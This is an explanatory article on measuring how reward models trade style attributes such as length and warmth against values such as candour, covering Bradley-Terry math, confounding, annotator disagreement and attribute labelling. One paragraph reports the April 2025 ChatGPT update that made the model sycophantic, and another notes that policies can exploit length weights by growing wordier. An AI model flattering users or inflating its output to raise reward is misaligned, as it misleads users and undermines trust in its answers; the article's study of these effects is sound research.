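# Measuring how reward models trade off style and values

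## Reward models and what it means to trade attributes off

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, an estimate of how much people would like that response. Developers of language models use this number as a training signal, so properties that raise it tend to become more common in what the finished model writes. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course on training language models, lists helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste among the things that go into the number, along with the annotator's psychology and the interface the annotator used.

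A reward model combines all of these properties into a single score, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another. For example, a long, friendly answer may outscore a curt but correct one. Measuring the trade-off means finding out how much each property adds to the score and how much of one makes up for a shortfall in another.

### From comparisons to a score

Reward models learn from preference data, which records the response a person or model preferred out of two or more to the same prompt. Developers collect comparisons rather than marks out of ten because, as *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) notes, relative judgements are often easier to obtain from both people and AI evaluators than calibrated scores are.

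In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the textbook behind the course, Lambert (2025) describes how annotators label preferences. An annotator reads a conversation with two candidate replies and marks a point on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Some scales have a midpoint for ties, but an early one at Anthropic had eight points and so forced a choice. The usual practice is to keep only which response won, so most of this detail is lost. Lambert also warns that the "chosen" response need not be correct, because the annotator only preferred it to the alternative and both may have been wrong.

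To build the reward model, a developer usually takes an existing language model and adds a small output layer that produces a single number. The network scores the two responses in each pair separately, and training adjusts its parameters to raise the chosen response's score relative to the other's. The Bradley-Terry model converts the gap between the scores into a probability of winning. Because only the gap matters, adding ten to every score would change nothing, and a score of 3.2 means very little on its own. The datasets can be very large; *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes eight open reward models trained on 26 million preference pairs. The network learns only from the record of which responses won, and no one tells it what honesty is or that honesty should count for more than bullet points.

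The developer can then use the reward model to steer a policy, the language model whose responses the developer wants to improve. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers normally subtract a penalty from the score when the policy drifts far from a frozen copy of its starting point. In rejection sampling, which is simpler, the policy writes a batch of candidates for each prompt (ten to thirty or more, according to Lambert), and the developer fine-tunes it on the top-scoring ones. Best-of-N sampling gives the user the highest-scoring of N candidates and leaves the policy unchanged. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, treats it as a way of using more computation at the time of use.

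### LLM judges

Many studies of style and values test an LLM judge, a language model prompted to choose the better of two responses, rather than a reward model. Lambert reproduces an influential prompt from MT-Bench, a 2023 chat evaluation. It instructs the judge to give a short explanation and then a verdict of A, B or tie, and to ignore the order and length of the responses. A standard reward model takes no such instructions. It learns its standards from the data, so a developer who dislikes them has to retrain it or adjust its scores.

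When an LLM judge compares two responses, which one comes first can affect its verdict. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of ratings for websites, therefore ran the judge on every pair twice, with the sides swapped, and averaged the accuracy. A reward model scores each response alone, so order doesn't affect it. LLM judges can also work this way. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) distinguishes pairwise comparison from direct assessment, in which the judge gives a single response an absolute score. An LLM judge can also explain its verdict in words, though the explanation may not describe what actually determined it. Reward models that output only a number take little compute to run but, as *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) puts it, give no explicit account of why one response is preferred.

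Papers differ on what counts as a reward model. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) includes general-purpose language models with a judging prompt as one family of reward models. *RightDiff* (2026) distinguishes these prompted judges from scalar reward models, which output one number, and from "generative reward models", which developers train to write out a judgement before giving a preference. *RightDiff* also describes prompted judges as prone to stylistic shortcuts because they apply no structured evaluation protocol. That may or may not hold for a particular scalar reward model. If a study finds that length affects GPT-4's verdicts as a judge, researchers would have to repeat the test on a reward model before claiming the same effect there.

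### Attributes, weights and exchange rates

Suppose a person asks a chatbot whether cooked rice left on the counter overnight is safe to eat. One reply is ten words long: "No. Throw it out. Reheating will not destroy the toxin." The other is ninety words long. It offers sympathy about the wasted dinner, says that kitchens and stomachs differ, and encourages the person to do whatever feels right. The reward model scores the ninety-word reply 0.5 higher.

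The two replies differ in several attributes. An attribute is any property that can vary between responses and that someone can label or count. Length and warmth are style attributes because they concern how something is said. Candour, the readiness to state an unwelcome truth plainly, is a value attribute because it concerns the priorities a reply reflects. Respect for the person's autonomy, which the long reply at least hints at, is also a value attribute. Factual accuracy is an attribute that doesn't fit neatly into either category.

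The weight of an attribute is the change in score when that attribute increases by one unit and the others stay fixed. For an LLM judge that only names a winner, the weight is the change in the log-odds of winning (the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of winning to the probability of losing). Machine-learning engineers also call a network's internal parameters "weights", but an attribute weight summarizes how the score behaves and can't be looked up inside the network.

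The weights of two attributes determine their exchange rate, which is the amount of one that offsets the loss of one unit of the other and keeps the score the same. Economists call this the marginal rate of substitution. If candour adds 1.0 to the score and each extra word adds 0.01, a reply that loses its candour needs a hundred more words to keep the same score.

Can the rice example reveal these numbers? Keep only three attributes, and count warmth and candour as simply present or absent. The long reply has eighty more words, has warmth and lacks candour, so its lead is

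$$80\,w_{\text{length}} + w_{\text{warmth}} - w_{\text{candour}} = 0.5$$

This is one equation with three unknowns, and very different reward models satisfy it. The three below are invented.

| Hypothetical reward model | Per extra word | Warmth | Candour | Lead of the long reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on all three | 0.01 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.8 + 0.7 − 1.0 = 0.5 |
| No weight on length | 0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0 + 1.5 − 1.0 = 0.5 |
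| No weight on candour | 0.005 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 + 0.1 − 0 = 0.5 |

If a reward model puts weight on all three attributes, a hundred extra words can make up for a loss of candour. If it puts no weight on length, no number of extra words can do so, and if it puts no weight on candour, a policy can drop candour without losing any reward. A developer would want to treat these three models quite differently, even though they give exactly the same result on the rice question. An annotator's choice would provide even less information than the score, since it gives only the direction of the gap.

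More comparisons help only if the attributes don't always vary together. If every warm reply in a dataset is also long, a million pairs can't separate the effect of warmth from the effect of length any better than one pair can. Statisticians call this confounding, and it is the central difficulty in estimating weights from text that people or models wrote for other purposes.

Some rewards have explicit trade-offs between attributes. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), on training AI research agents, defines a hand-built reward that adds 0.5 times a content score, 0.2 times a format score, 0.2 times a citation score and 0.1 times a score for using search. A report that loses 0.1 on content can therefore make up the loss by gaining 0.25 on format. But the content score comes from an LLM judge that marks each criterion from 0 to 4, and good formatting could raise those marks, an effect the formula wouldn't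 show. A learned reward model has no such formula. The effect of warmth on its score may also vary by prompt, from large for someone in mourning to almost none for someone debugging a spreadsheet, so a single weight is always an average over a particular set of prompts and responses.

### Annotators, reward model, policy

Claims about people, about a reward model and about the chatbot are separate, though it is easy to move from one to the next without noticing.

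An annotator choosing between the two rice replies also gives some weight to kindness and some to avoiding food poisoning. The choice is not purely personal, because developers write guidelines that crowdworkers then interpret, as Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. Lambert lists as an open question whether professional annotators follow their instructions or their own values.

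A reward model doesn't necessarily reproduce those weights. Christian and colleagues took ten open reward models that ranked high on a public leaderboard and gave each the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They then scored every token (a word or fragment of a word) in the model's vocabulary as a possible answer, roughly 128,000 tokens for some models and 256,000 for others. The models' rankings correlated positively but varied considerably. One model ranked "LOVE" highest, while another from the same developer ranked "freedom" highest.

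Part of the difference seems to come from the base model, the pretrained language model that the developer starts from. Christian and colleagues found that closeness on the leaderboard was the main predictor of which reward models had similar rankings (a coefficient of 0.69), and that a shared base model added a little (0.05). They conclude that reward models appear to inherit idiosyncratic biases from their base models. The base-model effect is small, and the one-word answers being ranked differ greatly from ordinary replies. Still, reward models that differ this much cannot all accurately reproduce one set of human weights.

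A policy's behaviour depends on more than the reward model's weights. A policy trained on a reward model with a small weight on length and a large one on candour may still become much wordier and hardly more candid, because adding words is easier than learning when to deliver bad news. The penalty for drifting from the starting policy also limits some changes. In best-of-N sampling, a weight on length has no effect if all the candidates are equally long.

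There is evidence for a gap at this stage too. Lambert calls benchmark accuracy "a proxy for a proxy", and *Skywork-Reward-V2* cites studies in which reward models' scores on the RewardBench benchmark correlated weakly or even inversely with their results in policy training or best-of-N sampling. Those studies concern accuracy rather than weights, but they show that a reward model that scores well on a benchmark can still produce a disappointing policy.

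Changing what the reward favours can change the policy quickly. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, and the relative weights of these signals shape the models' behaviour. The update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In a published account, OpenAI said it believed that the update's changes had together weakened the primary signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. This was an early assessment of several changes made together, so it is unclear how much the clicks contributed.

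### Longer and warmer is sometimes better

A positive weight on length can be reasonable. In an example from Lambert's lecture, an annotator compares "Paris." with a longer answer that adds the year the city became the capital and mentions the Eiffel Tower. The annotator picks the longer answer, which is a reasonable choice unless the person asking wanted a single word, because it gives more information. A reward model trained on many such pairs would give longer answers higher scores, and those scores would often be justified.

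Length bias is the narrower fault of preferring longer responses more than their added content justifies. A word count alone cannot show whether the preference is justified. Lambert observes that average users often like longer, complete answers, and that such answers can feel more thorough or trustworthy to someone evaluating them quickly. The ninety-word reply about the rice might well feel thorough, even though it has almost no content.

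Warmth raises the same difficulty. To illustrate style, Lambert's book compares two replies to a person panicking about a presentation the next day. The blunt reply recommends practice, sleep and less overthinking. The warm one acknowledges that the situation is stressful and suggests choosing one or two points that the audience should remember. The warm reply also gives better advice, so the two differ in content even though they were written to show a difference in style. And for someone in a panic, a little warmth is arguably part of a good answer. Whether a reward model gives an attribute too much weight depends on what people want from the response, which has to be measured separately.

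To measure a reward model's trade-offs, a researcher chooses the attributes, decides how to label or count them, and collects or writes responses in which the attributes vary separately. The reward model scores the responses. A statistical model turns the scores into a weight for each attribute, and the weights give the exchange rates. The researcher can then compare the reward model's weights with people's, correct any that look wrong, and measure again.

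## From choices to weights: random utility and the Bradley-Terry model

A record that one reply was chosen over another doesn't show how much weight the chooser gave to each quality of the replies. To infer from many such records that candour counts for more than warmth, a researcher needs a model of how people choose, usually a random utility model. This model assumes that a chooser assigns each option a value with a systematic part and a random part, then picks the option with the higher total.

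### From random utility to a choice probability

Let $r_A$ and $r_B$ be the systematic values of two replies to the same prompt, and $\varepsilon_A$ and $\varepsilon_B$ the random parts. Write $\Delta$ for the gap $r_A - r_B$. The annotator picks A when

$$r_A + \varepsilon_A > r_B + \varepsilon_B, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad \varepsilon_B < \Delta + \varepsilon_A$$

The random part covers everything that affects the choice but isn't in $r$, such as a lapse of attention or a personal taste. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, make explicit the version that reward modelling usually assumes. In it, every response has one fixed true value, and each annotator adds a personal bias to that value and then chooses without randomness. The choice looks random only because the developer doesn't know which annotator will make it.

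A probability requires a distribution for the random parts. The standard assumption is that they are independent draws from the same Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right. A Gumbel draw falls below $t$ with probability $\exp(-e^{-t})$, and its density at $t$ is $e^{-t}\exp(-e^{-t})$. Suppose $\varepsilon_A$ equals $t$. Then A wins if $\varepsilon_B$ falls below $\Delta + t$, which has probability $\exp(-e^{-\Delta}e^{-t})$. Averaging over every possible $t$ gives

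$$P(A \succ B) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-t}\exp(-e^{-t})\exp(-e^{-\Delta}e^{-t})\,dt$$

The two exponentials combine, and the substitution $s = e^{-t}$ leaves an easy integral:

$$P(A \succ B) = \int_0^{\infty} e^{-(1+e^{-\Delta})s}\,ds = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the gap, written $\sigma(\Delta)$. Rearranging the equation gives the Bradley-Terry model, in which the log-odds of preferring A equal $r_A - r_B$. In the rice example, the long reply scored 0.5 higher, so the model predicts that 62% of annotators would prefer it.

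Zermelo introduced the formula in a 1928 paper on rating chess players, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces this history and collects more than a dozen other ways to derive the formula, several of which involve no random utility.

### The training loss, and a model without noise

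To train a reward model, a developer looks for scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In the form given in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), the loss to minimise is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)\right]$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. A pair with equal scores contributes 0.69 to the loss. If the chosen response leads by 2 the contribution drops to 0.13, and if it trails by 2 the contribution is 2.13. The pressure to widen a gap is $1 - \sigma(\text{gap})$, so training pushes hard on a pair in the wrong order (0.88 when the chosen response trails by 2) and gently on one already well separated (0.12 when it leads by 2).

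A sports team plays many matches, but a typical response in reward modelling appears in a single comparison. Sun and colleagues contrast this with a public chatbot arena that compared 130 language models more than 1.7 million times, or over 26,000 matches per model. An arena can estimate a separate score for each competitor, whereas a reward model has to predict the score of text that nobody has compared with anything. It can do so only from properties that responses share, so it makes sense to ask what weight those properties have.

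A trained scalar reward model has no random term, so it gives the same response the same score each time, apart from numerical rounding. In the rice example, the model ranks the long reply first on every run, and the 62% is a prediction about annotators. A researcher can therefore regress the model's scores directly on the attributes without a choice model.

Converting the scores into wins and losses first would discard information and can mislead. If the listed attributes fully explain the score, they predict every winner, and the weights in a logistic regression grow without limit. If the weights are finite, their size depends partly on what the researcher left off the list. Annotators do need a choice model, and so does an LLM judge that returns only a verdict, since its verdicts can change from run to run.

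### Weights and exchange rates

Now suppose that the score is a weighted sum of attributes, where $a_k$ is the amount of attribute $k$ in a response, $w_k$ is its weight, and $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt:

$$r(x,y) = c(x) + \sum_k w_k\, a_k(x,y)$$

Subtracting the scores of two responses to the same prompt removes $c(x)$ and leaves

$$\log\frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = \sum_k w_k\,\big(a_k(x,A) - a_k(x,B)\big)$$

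Sun and colleagues credit Springall (1973) with writing a competitor's ability as a linear combination of its features. This turns the problem into an ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two sides' features. The later regressions with style terms all build on it.

If attribute 1 changes by $\delta_1$ and attribute 2 by $\delta_2$, the score stays the same when $w_1\delta_1 + w_2\delta_2 = 0$. A response that loses one unit of attribute 2 therefore needs $w_2/w_1$ more units of attribute 1 to keep its score, and this ratio is the exchange rate between the two attributes. Marketing researchers use the same method to find how much a consumer would pay for a feature. *Preference Measurement*, a textbook chapter, divides the feature's weight by the weight on price and reverses the sign. Responses have no price, but we can measure the exchange rate in words instead because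 words are easy to count.

A ratio is unstable when its denominator is close to zero. Suppose candour has a weight of 1.0 and each word has a weight of 0.01 ± 0.008. The value of candour then lies anywhere between 56 and 500 words. Reporting the two weights with their margins of error is more informative in such cases.

The weighted sum also assumes that attributes don't interact, so that warmth adds as much to a short reply as to a long one. *Preference Measurement* warns that omitting interactions biases the remaining weights. A researcher who suspects an interaction can add a term for it, and the exchange rate then depends on the kind of reply.

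### Constants and scale

Because $c(x)$ cancels, comparisons within prompts cannot determine it. A reward model could add 5 to the score of every response to a cooking prompt, subtract 3 from the score of every response to a tax prompt, and fit the data equally well. Scores for responses to different prompts are therefore not comparable without further evidence. A regression that mixes prompts should give each prompt its own intercept.

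Cattelan (2012) makes the same point with drinks in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*. Two tasting studies can be combined only if they share at least one drink, and two people can have identical preferences even though one likes all the drinks and the other likes none. Sun and colleagues argue for asking annotators to compare responses to different prompts, which would help determine the constants.

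One attribute may also be the exact sum of others. If every word in a reply is either in a list or in a paragraph, then total words, list words and paragraph words cannot all have separate weights. *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model with Parametric Multivariate Utility* (2026) handles such cases by imposing linear constraints on the weights. These constraints make the calculation possible, but the researcher chooses them rather than estimating them from the data.

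The scale of the weights is harder to interpret. If the random parts are $s$ times as large, the choice probability becomes

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\sum_k w_k\,\big(a_k(x,A) - a_k(x,B)\big)}{s}\right)$$

and only the ratios $w_k/s$ affect the choices. Suppose one group of annotators has weights of 0.6 on warmth and 0.9 on candour, and another has 1.2 and 1.8. Both groups have the same exchange rate, with 1.5 units of warmth making up for one of candour. Now offer each group a reply that gains a unit of candour and loses a unit of warmth. The first group picks it with probability 0.57 and the second with probability 0.65. The second group may care twice as much about both attributes, or it may care exactly as much and choose with half the noise. Its choices fit either account equally well. Swait and Louviere set out this problem for marketing researchers in 1993.

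This mistake is easy to make with real data. Williams's *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups* uses Allison's example of biochemists' promotion to associate professor, in which the coefficient on duration is 1.91 for men and 1.41 for women. The gap could mean that time counts for less when the candidate is a woman, or only that unmeasured factors vary more among the women. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* describes a similar dispute about consumers, in which some researchers hold that much of the apparent variation in people's weights is variation in scale, where all of one person's weights are larger or smaller together.

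Differences in scale also complicate comparisons between reward models. A reward model's scores contain no noise, but noisy training labels tend to shrink the gaps between scores, and longer training can widen them. A length weight of 0.02 in one model and 0.01 in another therefore does not mean that length matters more in the first. Researchers should compare exchange rates, or divide each weight by the spread of that model's scores over the same responses. Exchange rates are safer when the noise is common to both attributes, because the scale then cancels.

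### One utility for all annotators

The derivation assumed that a response has the same systematic value for every annotator and that personal differences are independent random terms. People who disagree about values violate the independence assumption, because someone who dislikes blunt replies dislikes all of them.

Suppose that 80% of annotators have a weight of +3 on some attribute, such as a warning about risks, and 20% have a weight of −3. Each annotator follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly. In pairs that differ by one unit of the attribute, the response with more of it wins with probability

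$$0.8\,\sigma(3) + 0.2\,\sigma(-3) = 0.8(0.953) + 0.2(0.047) = 0.772$$

A model fitted to the pooled choices gives the attribute a weight of about 1.22, the log-odds of 0.772. The mean weight is $0.8(3) + 0.2(-3) = 1.8$, and no annotator has a weight near either figure. If everyone gives accuracy a weight of 1, and some pairs differ only in accuracy, the exchange rate between the two attributes is 1.22 in the pooled model but 1.8 using the mean weights.

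The pooled fit barely changes when the minority's preference gets stronger. If the 20% had a weight of −12, the mean weight would fall to zero, but the pooled weight would fall only from 1.22 to 1.16. The minority already voted against the attribute 95% of the time, so a stronger preference could change few of their votes.

The failure can be detected in the win rates. A weight of 1.22 per unit predicts that a response with two more units wins 92% of the time, but in this population it wins only 80%. Win rates that level off well below 100% suggest that a minority consistently wants the opposite. If the dataset identifies its annotators, fitting the model to each person or group tests this directly. A later section covers measured differences between people.

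*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a general account of the problem. It uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity or the instruction the annotator was following. Its main theorem shows that a reward model fitted to unlimited comparisons of random pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability that a response beats the others in the collection. The name comes from a voting rule that ranks candidates in the same way.

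A Borda count depends on which other responses are in the collection, and that can reverse the sign of a weight. For example, suppose three in five annotators rank a blunt correction first, a gentle correction second and an evasive reply last, while the other two rank gentle first, evasive second and blunt last. If the data contain only the two corrections, blunt wins 60% of the time and leads by about 0.4. If the data also include the evasive reply and every pair is compared equally often, blunt beats each rival 60% of the time. Gentle beats blunt 40% of the time and evasive always, so its average win rate is higher. The Bradley-Terry fit then puts gentle ahead by about 0.3, although the annotators' preferences are unchanged and most still prefer blunt. A weight on gentleness estimated from these scores would be negative in the first dataset and positive in the second.

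Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate how a reward model can neglect strong feelings with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose, with invented numbers, that mentioning the grants lowers utility by one unit for 80% of users and raises it by ten units for the other 20%. The average gain is 1.2 units, but the mention loses 80% of comparisons, so the reward model learns to give it a lower score. Counting intensity isn't always an improvement, though. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

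The ranking matches average utility when hidden context adds the same kind of independent noise to every response. Disagreement about typos may come close to this, but disagreement about abortion or blunt medical advice probably doesn't, because it concerns some responses much more than others. Another theorem shows that no method using only anonymous comparisons can always recover the order of average utilities, however many comparisons it has, because they don't reveal how much people care.

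Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested reward models on chat data. They used Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which annotators chose the more helpful and honest response in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. They trained one reward model on each half and one on both, without labeling which standard each comparison in the combined data followed. They then used the models to score pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into producing harmful content. The jailbreak rate below is the share of pairs in which the reward model preferred the harmful response. Helpfulness accuracy is how often the model agreed with annotators on ordinary helpfulness comparisons.

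| Training data | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful half | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmless half | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both halves | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model's trade-off between helpfulness and harm comes from a mixture of two labelling tasks in proportions the dataset's designers chose, so its weights don't represent one population's view of how much help justifies how much harm. The experiment doesn't isolate the Borda effect, since any way of blending the two halves would probably give a result somewhere in between. In a separate test on artificial data that does isolate it, the learned scores followed the Borda count closely and departed from average utility, as the theorem predicts.

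Distributional preference learning gives each response a range of possible scores, and the width of the range helps detect pooling. In one version, the responses themselves accounted for 89% of the variation in utility when the model was trained on the helpful half of the data and 77% on the harmless half, but only 53% on both together. A drop like that is a reason to split the data before interpreting any weight.

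### Transitivity

The Bradley-Terry model requires odds to multiply. If A beats B by two to one and B beats C by three to one, A must beat C by six to one. In an equivalent test from Hamilton and colleagues, the cycle "A beats B, B beats C, C beats A" should be exactly as probable as the reverse cycle for any three items.

A sensible annotator can fail this test. Suppose she picks the more accurate reply when the difference in accuracy is obvious, meaning at least two points, and otherwise picks the friendlier one. Three replies have accuracy and friendliness scores of X (1, 3), Y (2, 2) and Z (3, 1). She prefers X to Y and Y to Z because they are friendlier, but Z to X because it is clearly more accurate. Each reply wins once and loses once, so a Bradley-Terry fit gives all three the same score, even though she has a firm preference within each pair. No fixed exchange rate between friendliness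 and accuracy describes her choices, because she gives up friendliness for accuracy only when the difference in accuracy is large enough.

A scalar reward model cannot produce a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, because it ranks responses by a single number. Its scores therefore can't show whether the annotators' choices were cyclic. Only the preference data can show this, and only if annotators compared the same three responses in all three pairings, which is rare in ordinary datasets. An LLM judge that compares pairs can also produce cycles, so a researcher should have it judge all three pairings for some sets of three responses before summarising its verdicts with a set of weights.

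### Independence from irrelevant alternatives

The model also implies that the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available. The Stata statistics manual, in *Random utility models, assumptions, and estimation*, gives an example in which people drive twice as often as they walk. A new bus service then takes a quarter of all trips. The model predicts that driving will still be twice as common as walking, with half of all trips made by car and a quarter on foot. If most of the bus passengers used to walk, that prediction is wrong. Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, called the property "quite unrealistic in many choice situations" and proposed a model that lets the random parts of similar options be correlated.

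Correlated random parts matter when annotators compare two replies, as well as when they rank several, even though a pair has no third option to change the odds. To use invented percentages, suppose two replies are identical except that one has a wrong date. Whatever an annotator feels about the tone applies to both replies and cancels out, so 95% of annotators might pick the correct one, which gives accuracy a weight of 2.9. If the same error appears in one of two replies that also differ in tone, length and structure, annotators might pick the correct one only 60% of the time, for a weight of 0.4. They may care equally about the date in both cases, with the weight lower in the second only because their reactions to the other differences add noise.

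Weights from near-identical pairs and weights from unrelated pairs therefore don't belong on one scale. Estimating them separately shows whether the trade-off also differs. If every weight is smaller by a similar factor in the unrelated pairs, the difference comes from noise in the choices, and the ratios between weights stay about the same. If the weight on accuracy shrinks much more than the weight on warmth, the trade-off depends on the kind of pair being compared.

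### Logistic errors

Replacing the Gumbel draws with normal ones turns the Bradley-Terry model into the Thurstone model, which uses the normal curve in place of the logistic one. According to Hamilton and colleagues, the two usually give very similar fits. Their scores are in different units, however. Cattelan fits a Thurstone model to a survey of 303 Viennese economics students who chose between universities for a semester abroad. London leads Paris by 0.42, which means a 66% chance that a student prefers London. In the Bradley-Terry model, the same preference corresponds to a gap of about 0.68.

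Careless annotators distort the estimated weights more than the choice between these two curves does. Suppose one choice in ten is a random click. A mild style attribute with a true weight of 1 then appears to have a weight of 0.89. A serious harm with a true weight of 6 appears to have a weight of only 2.9, because the harmless reply is chosen at most 95% of the time. The exchange rate between them falls from 6 to about 3.3. Random clicks shrink the largest weights most, so they lead us to underestimate how much style it would take to offset a strongly held value.

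We can check the Bradley-Terry model's fit by grouping pairs by their predicted utility gap and comparing the predicted and actual win rates in each group. Careless clicks and a dissenting minority both make the actual rates level off before the predicted ones do as the gap grows. Repeated choices by the same annotator can distinguish the two causes, because careless errors are random, while a dissenter chooses consistently.

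Large gaps are difficult to measure even when the model is right. A gap of 4 corresponds to a win rate of 98.2% and a gap of 6 to 99.8%, and distinguishing these rates takes a lot of data. For this reason, Sun and colleagues recommend comparing responses that are fairly close in value. A researcher who wants to measure the weight on a grave harm will learn more by giving the harmful response a large compensating advantage than by running comparisons that response always loses.

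### When only the order is right

Sun and colleagues prove that, given enough data and some conditions on the true reward, a neural network trained with the Bradley-Terry loss recovers the true reward up to an additive constant. They then argue that a reward model used to choose the best of several responses only has to rank them correctly, which any increasing transformation of the true reward does. Their alternative is an ordinary classifier that takes one response at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison. The predicted log-odds of winning serve as the response's score.

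This seems right as an argument about selecting responses, but it weakens the case for reading weights off the scores. Exponentiating a reward of 0.6 per unit of warmth plus 0.9 per unit of candour keeps all responses in the same order. But for a reply with neither attribute, a unit of warmth now adds 0.82 and a unit of candour adds 1.46, a ratio of 1.78 instead of 1.5. For a reply that already has one unit of each, another unit of warmth adds 3.68. The transformed score therefore has no fixed additive weights.

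The exchange rate survives if one measures it as the amount that restores the score. For a transformation $h$ with positive slope, a small change in either attribute gets multiplied by the same slope $h'(r)$, and

$$\frac{h'(r)\,w_2}{h'(r)\,w_1} = \frac{w_2}{w_1}$$

In the example, 1.5 units of warmth still exactly offset the loss of one unit of candour. A researcher who can adjust an attribute by degrees should therefore add it until the score returns to its starting point. Dividing one average effect by another is riskier, but it may be the only option when attributes are either present or absent. A countable attribute such as length can then serve as the common unit, provided the reward model gives it some weight and the extra words change nothing else.

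High ranking accuracy is no evidence that a reward model's additive weights are right, though it is the usual evidence that the model is good. Whether this matters depends on how the model is used. Best-of-N sampling picks the same response under any increasing transformation of the scores. Reinforcement learning averages the scores and subtracts a penalty for drifting from the starting policy, so a transformation that stretches the top of the scale can change which behaviour is optimal.

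## Choosing the attributes and labelling them in responses

A regression can only estimate weights for attributes that somebody has chosen and recorded. If nobody records candour in the two rice replies, its effect will show up in the weights for length, warmth or any other recorded attribute that tends to occur with it. A researcher can count attributes in the text, ask a language model to label them, ask people to rate them, or search preference data for differences that nobody thought to list. Most studies combine these methods.

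### Counts

A short program can count words, headings, list items and exclamation marks in millions of responses at almost no cost, with the same result every time. For length and formatting, the count is nearly the same thing as the attribute, once the researcher has settled details such as whether code counts as words.

For any other attribute, a count is only a proxy. Warm replies may tend to have more exclamation marks, but a warm reply can have none, and an urgent one like "Stop! Call an ambulance!" has two. Some text proxies match people's perceptions badly, as a later section describes. To check a proxy, the researcher can take pairs of replies whose counts clearly differ and ask a few people which reply has more of the attribute.

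Counts also help catch careless labels. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask a language model for scores and mix in questions with known answers, such as how many question marks a sentence contains. If the model gets these wrong, they rescore the batch.

### Labels from a language model

A language model can label attributes that no program can count, such as empathy or the soundness of an argument. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed a model two responses to the same prompt and asked which had more of one named attribute, rather than which was better, because the attribute could be a fault such as verbosity or harmfulness. They made a separate call for each attribute and ran each call twice, swapping the order of the responses the second time. They kept a label only if the model picked the same response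 both times.

Swapping the order of the responses mattered because the two smallest models tested, with 0.8 billion and 2 billion parameters, picked whichever response came second about 80% of the time. If each model had been asked only once, many of the attribute labels would have reflected position bias.

The number of calls is twice the number of pairs multiplied by the number of attributes, so costs grow quickly. A thousand pairs and ten attributes take 20,000 calls, which is affordable. Labelling the full collection Cao and colleagues used would take 8.7 million calls for a single model.

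Many of the labels are also empty. On average, the models gave a consistent answer for verbosity in 65% of pairs, for final-answer correctness in 35% and for harmfulness in 13%. An empty label may mean that the responses are equal, that the attribute doesn't apply, or that the model couldn't tell. A regression that codes all of these as zero treats them alike. The labels also record only the direction of a difference, so a response with ten more words gets the same label as one with five hundred more. Cao and colleagues collected ratings of the size of each difference but didn't analyse them.

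A labelling model cannot reliably label accuracy on subjects where it lacks the relevant facts. If it has wrongly learned that reheating makes old rice safe, it will label the wrong reply as the accurate one whichever reply comes first, so swapping their order won't detect the error. Accuracy labels need checking against answer keys or expert judgements, and labels for warmth or respect against people's judgements.

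### Ratings by people

Human ratings are the natural standard for attributes that depend on how a reply comes across, but they are expensive. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) object to reward models that need human ratings on several dimensions because such ratings are expensive, make the task more complicated and vary more between annotators.

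A small study by Cao and colleagues gives some idea of how consistent people are. Seven raters compared 23 pairs of responses, first choosing the better response and then answering two or three attribute questions. Any two raters agreed on the better response 62.1% of the time and on the attributes 92.3% of the time. The researchers had picked pairs whose differences were easy to see, so agreement on ordinary pairs would probably be lower.

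The order of the questions is also a weakness, as Cao and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who has just chosen reply A may be inclined to rate it as clearer and more insightful too. If that happens, the attribute ratings partly repeat the preference they are supposed to explain, and the weights come out too large. It is safer to have one group rate attributes and a different group choose the better reply.

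### Features discovered from preference data

All of these methods start from a list of attributes, which can leave out something that matters. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) instead derives the attributes from the data, in three steps.

The first step is to turn each response in a pair into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and subtract one embedding from the other. A sparse autoencoder then learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features. On average only four are active for any pair, which encourages each feature to stand for one recognisable kind of difference.

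In the second step, a language model reads five pairs with high values on a feature and describes what distinguishes the responses, for example "uses emojis". Another model uses that description to label 300 new pairs. The researchers keep the feature if these labels correlate significantly with the feature's values.

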